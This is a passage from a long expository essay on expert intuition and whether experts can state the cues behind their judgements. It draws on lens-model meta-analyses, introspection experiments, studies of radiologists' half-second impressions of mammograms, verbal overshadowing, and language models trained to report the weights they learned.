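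- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge tends to depart from her own formula in the right direction.

Suppose a doctor estimates how long patients will stay in hospital from their age, temperature and blood pressure. (The numbers are invented.) The cues predict the length of stay fairly well, so R_e = 0.8. The doctor weights them sensibly but unsteadily, so G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.7. She also knows a little that the formula misses, so C = 0.1. Her accuracy is then

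(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.71) ≈ 0.50 + 0.04 ≈ 0.55,

after rounding.

A model of the doctor applies her usual weights without variation. For the model R_s is 1, so the second half of the equation is zero and its accuracy is G·R_e = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Replacing the doctor with the model loses the 0.04 that came from her extra knowledge but gains much more from consistency.

For the doctor to do better than her model, the second half of the equation would have to make up the whole difference between 0.72 and 0.504. That requires

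C > 0.216 / (0.6 × 0.714) ≈ 0.50,

about five times the C in the example.

The threshold can be much lower. Goldberg's typical clinician had a G of 0.68, an R_e of 0.46 and an R_s of 0.77, and with those values a C of about 0.13 would have been enough to beat the clinician's own model. When the cues predict the outcome poorly, they leave much of it unexplained, so even a slight ability to predict the rest helps. The clinicians' C averaged 0.08, which is below that threshold. When the judgements of all 29 clinicians were averaged, C was 0.13, and the averaged judgements beat their model because they were more consistent, which lowers the threshold.

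R_s is usually taken to measure consistency, but it also falls when a judge consistently follows a rule that isn't linear. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible reason models beat judges is that people's judgements are noisy. Another possible reason is that some clinicians had firm but mistaken beliefs about what certain profiles meant. A linear formula would remove the effect of those beliefs too, which would make it more accurate. Goldberg interpreted the earlier research as favouring noise, because linear formulas had typically predicted a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own repeated verdicts did.

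### How much experts know that a formula misses

C is the most important term for expert intuition. If experts rely on thousands of patterns that a short formula couldn't capture, their judgements should be right in ways the formula isn't, and C should be large.

C is small on average. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements, and found a mean C of 0.05. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their models' accuracy averaged 0.64. The final version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may be slightly different. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of 0.08 and leaves the term out as too small to matter. It corrects the other figures for problems such as unreliable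 measurement, which makes the models' advantage larger.

But most of the judges in these studies were not experts. Of the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth could classify, 200 used novices and only 27 used experts, and many were laboratory exercises with two or three cues. When a paper gave no value for C, they entered zero. They thought this was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data, but it means many of the zeros in the average are assumptions.

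The averages for experts look different from those for novices.

| Averages from the 2007 meta-analysis | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| G (match between the two formulas) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| R_e (predictability of the outcome) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| R_s (predictability of the judge) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| C (valid knowledge the formula misses) | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.67 | 0.51 |

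The model was clearly better than novices but ahead of experts by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the experts' additional knowledge made up for nearly all of their inconsistency. This is the best evidence in the lens model studies that experts have knowledge a linear formula cannot capture, although it comes from few tasks. The two groups were mostly doing different work, so the table does not show that experts are less accurate than novices at the same work.

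An expert's additional knowledge can also be ordinary. C was 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.03 where the experimenters supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that the judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. An expert could therefore have a high C because she noticed one more cue, which she would have named if asked.

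A linear formula will also miss a cue that works in both directions. If infected babies run either too hot or too cold, temperature may have no overall linear relation to infection, and the formula will give it almost no weight. It will miss combinations too, such as two signs that mean little separately but a lot together. And it gives each cue a fixed weight, although people often substitute one cue for another from case to case. An expert could state any of these three patterns in a sentence, so a high C doesn't prove that the knowledge is tacit.

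A low C doesn't prove that someone has no real pattern knowledge. If most of what the formula fails to explain in their judgements is random, a small amount of such knowledge will be hard to detect. Goldberg's C rose from 0.08 to 0.13 when he averaged the clinicians' judgements. A linear model can also evidently outperform someone without working the way he does, even when the true rule isn't linear. Goldberg describes an experiment in which people learned to judge combinations of size, shape and colour by a rule that depended on how these went together. One person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a linear model of that person correlated 0.89.

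Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, hypothesise that people can work out explicitly how much each cue adds and then add up the effects one at a time, but handle curved relations and combinations of cues by comparing a new case with remembered ones. If this is right, an expert is more likely to be able to explain the linear part of her judgement, and C mainly reflects the part that relies on remembered cases.

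### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had spent his on the successes of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, and were surprised by how much they agreed on.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an intuition can be skilled only if two conditions are met. First, the expert must work in a high-validity environment, where observable cues have a stable relation to later events or to the results of possible actions. Second, the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

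Firefighting and nursing meet the first condition fairly well, since a building that is about to collapse or a baby who is becoming ill probably gives some early sign. Share prices don't meet it, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed the price up. An environment can be valid without being certain. In poker, for example, the better player makes better bets but still loses many hands.

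The psychologist James Shanteau had sorted professions along similar lines in 1992. He found real expertise in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts and photo interpreters. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The second group mostly predict what people will do. Shanteau also thought experts judge better when the thing they are judging stays the same, as soil does.

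Political forecasting is the best-known failure of expert judgement. Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from highly educated and experienced specialists, and found that they were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that accurate long-term forecasting is impossible, because history is too complex and depends too much on accidents. As an example of such accidents, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

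Tetlock's result does not by itself show that the world is unpredictable. Experts may also fail because they have not learned to predict it. Einhorn's pathologists failed completely to predict survival, although their slides contained enough information to do so. The argument about share prices is stronger because it gives a reason why predictive cues can't exist and does not depend on anyone's forecasting record.

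In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these environments "wicked". He gives the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

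A record of that doctor's forecasts would have shown that they were very accurate. Accuracy is the first thing to check, but a good record is not enough if the expert's own actions help to bring about the outcome. People who hire staff or admit students face a milder version of this problem, because they never see how the applicants they turned down would have done.

### Confidence, and experts who are good at half their job

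As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt that he got to know the candidates and could tell how well each would do in training and later in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

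Kahneman and Klein hold that nothing in the experience of an intuition marks it as correct. People's confidence depends largely on whether their information fits together, so weak facts that repeat one another can make them confident. They give the example of Julie, who is about to graduate from university and could read fluently at the age of four. Most people asked to guess her average grade immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question about how precocious she was, without realizing it.

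Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90 per cent confident of a prediction are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Some professions do better. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to make judgements outside their field. Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

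An expert's skill can also be uneven within a single job. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and poor at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed, but that skill does not help her judge whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is typical of experts.

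An analyst who has had good feedback on some of her judgements carries the confidence she earned there over to others, where feedback is slow or missing. This makes her confidence a less reliable guide to her accuracy. It also makes more sense to trust or distrust particular kinds of judgement than a whole profession. A hospital might do well to act on a nurse's hunch about infection but ignore her hunch about which patients will return within a year.

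### Evidence for and against the conditions

The conditions had wide support by 2015, when Larrick and Feiler described a clear consensus that expertise in decision making exists but develops only in certain circumstances. They also show that the second condition, an adequate opportunity to learn, is vague about how much practice is needed and what kind. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, but some players have become grandmasters in 3,000. Many people also stop improving after years of easy cases, because improving further takes new and harder ones. Years of experience are therefore a poor measure of whether someone has had enough opportunity to learn.

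The first condition can become circular if the only evidence that an environment has high validity is that its experts succeed. R_e partly solves this problem because it measures how predictable the outcomes are without using anyone's judgement. However, it gives only a minimum estimate of predictability, since it covers only linear relations among the measured cues.

Using that measure, Karelaia and Hogarth found no correlation between G and R_e across their tasks, which Kahneman and Klein's account would not lead one to expect. People came about as close to the right weights in noisy environments as in predictable ones, but the same knowledge produced less accurate judgements in the noisy ones. With an R_e of 0.3, a judge who has a G of 0.9 and perfect consistency reaches an accuracy of only 0.27. So at least in simple tasks, low validity limits how accurate a skilled judge can be more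 than it prevents people from acquiring the skill. In field studies, however, judges were more consistent when the outcomes were more predictable, which is closer to what Kahneman and Klein describe.

Their emphasis on feedback also needs qualification. Karelaia and Hogarth looked at tasks that gave people about 100 trials to learn in. People who were told the right answer after each case did not learn more than others, after allowing for differences in the tasks and in how well people did at the start. Information about how the cues were really related to the outcome did help. This makes sense in a noisy task, where any single outcome may be a fluke. So a description in words or numbers taught people something that experience had not. But these results may not apply to a nurse who has spent years learning what sick babies look like, because that is far more experience than 100 trials with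 a few artificial cues.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often too poor to meet the second condition, an opportunity to learn the cues. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that doctors often don't find out whether they were right, because the patient doesn't return or goes to someone else. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, so these doctors may have good cues available but lack the opportunity to learn them.

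### "Specifiable, at least in principle"

Kahneman and Klein claim that valid cues must be specifiable in principle. This follows from their view of intuition as recognition, since an expert who recognises a situation must be responding to something in it. This is a convincing argument that the cues exist, but it does not establish who could specify them. An outsider with enough records might be able to, as Goldberg did when he described each of his clinicians with 11 weights, without needing to ask them anything. His result does not show whether the clinicians could have stated those weights themselves.

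Goldberg also had a considerable advantage because his cues were already numbers, whereas Einhorn's formula needed pathologists to look at the slides and code them first. A formula that includes "how abnormal the cells look, as rated by a pathologist" specifies how much weight to give that rating but not how to make it. The item "look of the baby" on Militello's list of signs of infection also relies on an expert to judge the look. A complete specification would have to break these judgements down into cues that a person without the skill, or a machine, could detect.

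A description of the cues an expert uses might be as long as the list of 270 million parameters in the chess network that plays without searching. A description of the cues a small child uses to tell a dog from a cat might need to be about that long too. Kahneman and Klein's phrase fits descriptions of this size as well as Goldberg's 11 weights, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether experts have reasons or a pattern store.

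More skilled judgement may even need a longer description. Goldberg could replace his clinicians with a few numbers partly because they had little valid knowledge beyond what was in those numbers. In tasks where all the cues are weak, there may be nothing more to know than roughly which ones matter, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that giving every cue equal weight usually works well. Short formulas have succeeded mainly in tasks of this kind, so their success is poor evidence that one could replace a chess master or a good fire commander.

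Even an accurate list of cues may not help someone who already has the skill. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Doctors in training did better when they read the list before they saw the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not the photograph followed. The list included features that had nothing to do with the disease, which the experienced doctors seem to have ignored when they looked in their own way. The experiment does not show how they would have done with a list of only the cues they normally use.

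Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be used to judge whether an intuition deserves trust, but not whether anyone can explain it. A child's judgement that an animal is a dog meets both conditions, even though she can't give her reasons. Larrick and Feiler mention the opposite case, an astrologer who may explain his forecasts consistently and even eloquently although they are unrelated to what happens. A hospital can use the conditions to decide whether to act on a nurse's hunch without asking her to justify it. To write her knowledge down for other nurses, it would need to find out which cues she actually uses and whether she can report them.

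## Experiments on whether people can report the basis of their judgements

Interviewers can't tell whether a cue that an expert names influenced the expert's judgement, but psychologists can test such claims in a laboratory. They change one detail, see whether people's judgements change with it, and ask those people whether the detail influenced them.

### Plausible causes and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe several small experiments of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, they posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

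In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Across eight prompts, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

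When the experimenters asked the students directly whether the word pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had. But these students may have been guessing. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the word pairs had probably affected.

Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain their judgements by considering what would plausibly cause a response of that kind. When asked why they liked a pair of stockings, people mention the knit because it is a plausible reason, unlike the pair's position on a table. On this theory, people give the right reason when the real cause is obvious, but they are no better able to identify it than anyone else.

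Their best evidence for this comes from describing the word-pair experiment to outsiders and asking how likely each prompt was to work. The outsiders' guesses resembled the participants' own reports, and neither matched the prompts' actual effects. Researchers could apply the same check to interviews with fire commanders. If officers who were not at a fire can predict which cues the commander will name, the commander may be drawing on what every officer knows about fires rather than on memory of that one.

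Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that something other than the detail they changed may often have mattered more to a participant. In the word-pair experiment, if 10 per cent of students name Tide without the prompt and 20 per cent with it, about half of the prompted students who named it would have done so anyway. A student who said he chose Tide because his mother used it may therefore have been right about his reason. Each student knew only his own case, and the prompt's influence shows up only when the groups are compared.

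Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that the participants had some access to their own reasons. They thought it would be more productive to ask under what conditions people have such access.

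A later method, choice blindness, avoids the comparison between groups. The experimenter shows someone photographs of two faces, asks which is more attractive, then hands over the chosen photograph and asks for reasons. On some trials, the experimenter uses a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Many people don't notice the switch and go on to explain why they preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found very few differences. Fluency and detail are therefore no sign that a reason is genuine. But the trick gives people false evidence about what they chose, which a nurse describing a real case does not have.

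### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson had asked for the wrong kind of report. In their theory, set out in 1980 and later expanded into the book *Protocol Analysis*, people can report only what passes through their attention. They are usually accurate if they report it as it occurs, or straight after a task that took a few seconds. If someone asks them later why they did something, they have to work out an answer and may fill the gaps with general beliefs.

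Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say the numbers as they occur to her, because they are already in words. Someone studying a chess position has to translate shapes and squares into words, which slows her down but should not change the course of her thinking. Ericsson and Simon count both as thinking aloud. But if the experimenter asks either person to justify each step, she has to think of things that would not otherwise have occurred to her, so she no longer reports the thinking she would have done in silence.

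The two positions agree about the stocking shoppers, although psychologists often treat the positions as opposites, as *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* does. The shoppers had to explain their choices after making them, and Ericsson and Simon trust that kind of report least.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested part of the theory in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. It compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked in silence. Both ways of talking tended to make the task take longer.

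This supports de Groot's use of think-aloud records, because it suggests that his players chose much the same moves as they would have chosen in silence. But it does not show that their reports were complete, and Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that they weren't. When a player recognises a position, only the result reaches her attention, and she also tends to stop noticing the steps of a skill she has practised for years.

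The theory also implies that compressed reasoning is harder to recover than it first seemed. An expert who still goes through the steps may no longer attend to them, so an interviewer's questions would lead her to work them out again instead of remembering them. Interviewers using the critical decision method at least ask what a commander saw at a particular moment, as Ericsson and Simon recommend, but often months or years later.

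### What professionals say about their own weights

Doctors and stockbrokers usually weigh several facts at once. To check how well a professional knows the weight she gives each fact, researchers estimate her weights from her decisions, as Goldberg did, and compare them with the weights she says she uses.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between how people said they weighed cues and how they actually weighed them. People tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how heavily they relied on a few major ones. In 1972 Slovic and two colleagues reported that stockbrokers who had been in the business longer described their own weights less accurately. They tested only a small group of brokers, but the result fits the idea that people stop noticing the steps of a judgement as they gain practice.

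Auditors did much better. In 1974 Robert Ashton asked practising auditors to rate companies' internal controls on the basis of a few yes-or-no facts, and found an average correlation of 0.89 between their stated and estimated weights. This may be partly because auditors learn explicit rules in training, for example that the person who approves a payment should not also record it. An auditor who followed the textbook in his judgements could describe his own weights well just by repeating it.

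Jonathan Evans, Clare Harries and colleagues (1995) studied how general practitioners decide whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The doctors read descriptions of many imaginary patients and rated how likely they were to prescribe the drug to each. They also said which facts they took into account. Their statements only partly matched their ratings, and some of the facts they mentioned had little detectable effect on the ratings.

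A doctor can be right about her own judgements despite a mismatch of this kind. Suppose, as an invented example, that she would never give a certain drug to a patient with kidney disease, but only one patient in 50 has it. Kidney disease then explains very little of the variation in her decisions, so a formula fitted to them will give it a small weight. If she says that it matters a great deal, she is right about what she would do when a patient has it. Some of the "minor cues" that people seem to overrate may be rare but decisive in the same way.

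How well people seem to know their own weights also depends on how researchers ask. In studies from 1989 and 1992, Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty had students make a long series of judgements and estimated each student's weights. They then showed the students sets of weights estimated for different people and asked them to pick out their own. Many could, including students whose stated weights had matched their estimated ones poorly.

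Recognising a policy (a person's set of weights) is easier than stating one and may take very little knowledge. A student who remembers only that he ignored the price can rule out every set that gives price a large weight, which may leave few others. So the finding shows that people know something about their policies that they fail to put into numbers, but it doesn't show that they know all the weights.

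It also suggests a practical way to combine outside reconstruction with an elicited report. Researchers could estimate an expert's weights from her decisions, show her the result alongside several alternatives, and ask which one she recognises. She would not have to produce the numbers herself, but the method would work only for cues the researchers had thought to include.

### Choosing homes and films

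The most thorough recent study of stated weights found much better self-knowledge than early work had led psychologists to expect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. In a separate study, other participants chose between real films in the same way and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

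For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the weights they reported and the weights that best fitted their choices. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. But even without them, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82.

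Morris and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated people's insight by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40 per cent of their participants decided this way. The others used shortcuts, such as choosing by one attribute or counting how many attributes favoured each home. Someone who reports a shortcut correctly can look mistaken if the researcher fits the wrong formula. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

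They also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, but gave the outsiders a much better chance. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants still described their own weights more accurately, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. So the participants were not relying only on common beliefs about what people want in a home, or on what anyone could infer from their choices.

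This does not prove that they observed their own thinking. For example, a participant may know from past experience that she hates small flats, and an observer would not know this. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not rule it out.

When asked to predict the results for homes, 147 decision researchers guessed 0.44 on average, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. They were evidently applying the older, pessimistic view to choices it did not fit.

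The study gives much less reason to revise that view for expert intuition. The table gave participants the name and value of every cue, whereas a nurse has to pick out the relevant signs in a baby before she can weigh them. Participants also had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. They were members of the public, not professionals judging cases from their own field. The accuracy of their reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and was unrelated to how much insight they said they had into themselves. An expert who feels sure that she understands her own judgements may therefore be no better at reporting them than one who is less sure.

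### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Researchers test whether such impressions contain real information by showing radiologists a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) too briefly for them to search it.

In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed experienced radiologists breast images for 500 milliseconds each, long enough for perhaps two deliberate glances. An outline of the breasts then replaced the image. The radiologists rated how abnormal the image had looked and marked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was.

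Evans and colleagues measured accuracy using d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often people correctly call abnormal images abnormal with how often they wrongly call normal images abnormal. A d′ of 0 means they did no better than chance. With a d′ of 1, a radiologist who is as likely to miss an abnormal image as to flag a normal one will flag about 69 per cent of the abnormal images and 31 per cent of the normal ones.

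| What the radiologists saw for half a second | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts of the same woman | 1.14 |
| One breast, with an abnormality | 1.16 |
| One breast, with the abnormality in the other breast | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse detail only | 0.26 |
| A small patch of tissue away from the abnormality | 0.33 to 0.40 |

When they saw both breasts, the radiologists marked the right place only 21 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The result for the opposite breast is more striking, because that breast had no visible abnormality. The radiologists seem to have responded to something spread through the tissue.

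The results with patches fit this explanation. Each patch showed about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches carried independent information, a radiologist who combined them would reach a d′ of √8 × 0.33 to √8 × 0.40, or about 0.9 to 1.1, which is close to what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts.

Evans and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. Radiologists often look for differences between the two breasts, but they still did better than chance when the experimenters paired breasts from different women. Their ratings also didn't follow other radiologists' judgements of breast density. The radiologists being tested were using a cue they could not point to, and the researchers had not fully identified it either. In most cases of tacit knowledge, people can report more than this. A nurse who can't explain her alarm can still say which baby worries her and often which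 part of its body.

Later researchers have extended the finding. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms from women who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists could detect the gist of cancer in these images, which other radiologists had reported as normal, although the signal is weak. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found the same effect, and radiologists did not consistently do better with unlimited viewing time. Untrained people did worse than the radiologists.

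There is good evidence that this ability comes from looking at many images. According to *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces*, turning mammograms upside down made experienced radiologists less accurate but had no effect on trainees. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical background saw tissue samples for half a second and classified them better than chance after a brief course of practice on such images. Their learning from examples fits the idea of a pattern store.

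#### Whether radiologists really cannot say where

There is stronger evidence that radiologists detect abnormalities than that they do so without locating them. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports that radiologists located abnormalities better than chance after 250 milliseconds and after one second. It suggests that other experiments underestimated how much radiologists know about location, partly because those experiments counted nearly correct marks as wrong and partly because some correct detections were lucky guesses.

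Guessing can explain only some of the gap. Suppose that a radiologist either sees an abnormality and its location or guesses, and that she flags 69 per cent of abnormal images and 31 per cent of normal ones. She must then have seen the abnormality in 55 per cent of the abnormal images and flagged about another 14 per cent by guessing (31 per cent of the remaining 45). A fifth of her correct detections would be guesses, but she should be able to locate the abnormality in the other four fifths.

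Radiologists may also register where a nodule is without being able to report it. In the experiment described in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, X-rays appeared for 200 milliseconds, and some contained a nodule that was irrelevant to the task. The nodule affected where radiologists directed their attention, but had no such effect on people without their training. The researchers did not establish whether the radiologists were aware of the nodule.

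*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* distinguishes two possible signals. One comes from a particular spot and guides the eyes towards it, and the other comes from the texture of the whole breast. If both are real, radiologists would know roughly where to look in experiments with obvious tumours, but not in experiments with the opposite breast. Only the second signal clearly goes beyond what a radiologist can report.

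Researchers may still be able to identify the texture without relying on radiologists' own descriptions. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* describes software that measured features across whole mammograms and used them to predict how radiologists would rate the images at a glance. A programmer can define such a feature exactly, but it may be a statistic that no radiologist could recognise from its description.

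The impression is not accurate enough to replace a proper reading. Evans and colleagues estimate that about three in 1,000 screened women have breast cancer. At a d′ of 1, a radiologist going by first impressions would flag two of those three women and about 309 of the 997 others. In ordinary screening in North America, radiologists recall about 100 women in 1,000 and miss 20 to 30 per cent of cancers. The impression is also unreliable. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023) reports poor agreement between 39 radiologists, with a score of 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same radiologist's two ratings of an image agreed only poorly to moderately.

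### When describing something makes judgement worse

If a judgement depends on something that people cannot easily put into words, asking them to try might interfere with it. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported such an effect in 1990 and called it verbal overshadowing. They showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some viewers then described the robber's face in writing, while others did an unrelated task, such as listing American states and their capitals. In one experiment, the viewers who had described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

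The effect has been replicated, but its size depends on timing. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated repeat experiments in many laboratories and announced their methods in advance. People who wrote the description immediately after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to identify the robber. For those who wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, the difference was 16 points.

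It is less clear that describing the face damages the memory of it. The robber was always in the line-up, so describing him could also have reduced correct identifications by making people more reluctant to choose anyone. Experiments by Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky (2004) support this explanation for at least some of the effect.

Giving reasons can also change people's preferences. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The students' ratings had an average correlation with the experts' ranking of 0.55 if they only tasted the jams, and 0.11 if they also wrote down reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating them. Wilson and Schooler think that the students who gave reasons went by whichever ones were easy to state, and that these reasons were often poor guides to how much they liked a jam.

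But Fox, Ericsson and Best found that explaining usually improves performance. The two results are compatible if explaining helps people with problems they can solve in steps, and hurts when they have to rely on how something looks or tastes. Ericsson (2002) also discusses verbal overshadowing in terms of the theory he developed with Simon. Being told to describe a face in detail demands much more than thinking aloud, so under the theory it can change what people do.

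Describing a perception may do less harm to experts' judgements than to those of people without training. Joseph Melcher and Schooler (1996) gave wines to people who rarely drank wine, regular drinkers with no training, and trained wine experts. Describing a wine made it harder for the regular drinkers to recognise it later, but not for the other two groups. Melcher and Schooler proposed that the regular drinkers could taste differences they had no words for, whereas the experts had learned suitable words along with the tastes. If so, interviewing a trained professional about her judgements is unlikely to harm them much, provided that her training gave her words for what she perceives. This might not hold for a radiologist's impression from a half-second glimpse, which an experiment could test by comparing her ratings with and without a written description.

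### Language models that report their own weights

Researchers usually have to estimate how much weight each factor carries in a person's choices, but with a language model they can choose the weights themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision makers and gave each a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights.

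The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and these matched the intended weights well (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate sessions, they asked each model to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices, because none appeared in those sessions.

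The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people look for in a flat does not explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also raised the correlations for new characters for whom the models had never received special weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Some of this gain may come from learning how to use the scale, for example that answers can be large negative numbers.

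The experiment shows that a system can learn weights purely from examples and still state them fairly well, so learning from cases does not by itself make knowledge impossible to report. But it does not show how the models produce their reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may have separately taught the models to give matching descriptions of themselves, without any introspection. Morris's participants may also have answered without introspection if they relied on settled beliefs about their own tastes.

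The parallel with people is also limited because the models only had to report five weights for attributes that already have names. That task is much closer to judging homes, as in Morris's study, than to reading a mammogram or evaluating a chess position. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the best correlations found in people, about 0.80, but similar scores do not imply a similar process.

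*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) goes beyond weights to test whether models can learn to describe their internal workings, which researchers can partly check by examining the network. It also tests whether a model explains itself better than another model can, the same comparison that Morris and colleagues made between participants and observers. A model generally did, even when the other model was more capable.

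Nobody can inspect a nurse's brain closely enough to do the same, but researchers could still use the training method. They could estimate how much weight the nurse gives each factor from her decisions about one set of cases, tell her where her account was wrong, and test whether she describes her judgements more accurately on another set.

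## Teaching experts' stated cues to beginners and to programs

A list of cues can help beginners even if the expert who supplied it wrongly believes she used them. If beginners who learn the list go on to judge as well as she does, the cues are sufficient for that level of performance. No interview can establish this, so teaching the cues to beginners and testing their judgments gives stronger evidence that an expert's skill can be put into words.

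If beginners don't improve after being taught an expert's cues, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the expert may have named the wrong cues or left some out, or the beginners may be unable to see them or need more practice using them. To check a success, some learners should get no instruction, for comparison, because people may improve just by doing a task twice. The test should also use cases that played no part in finding the cues.

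### One minute of chick sexing

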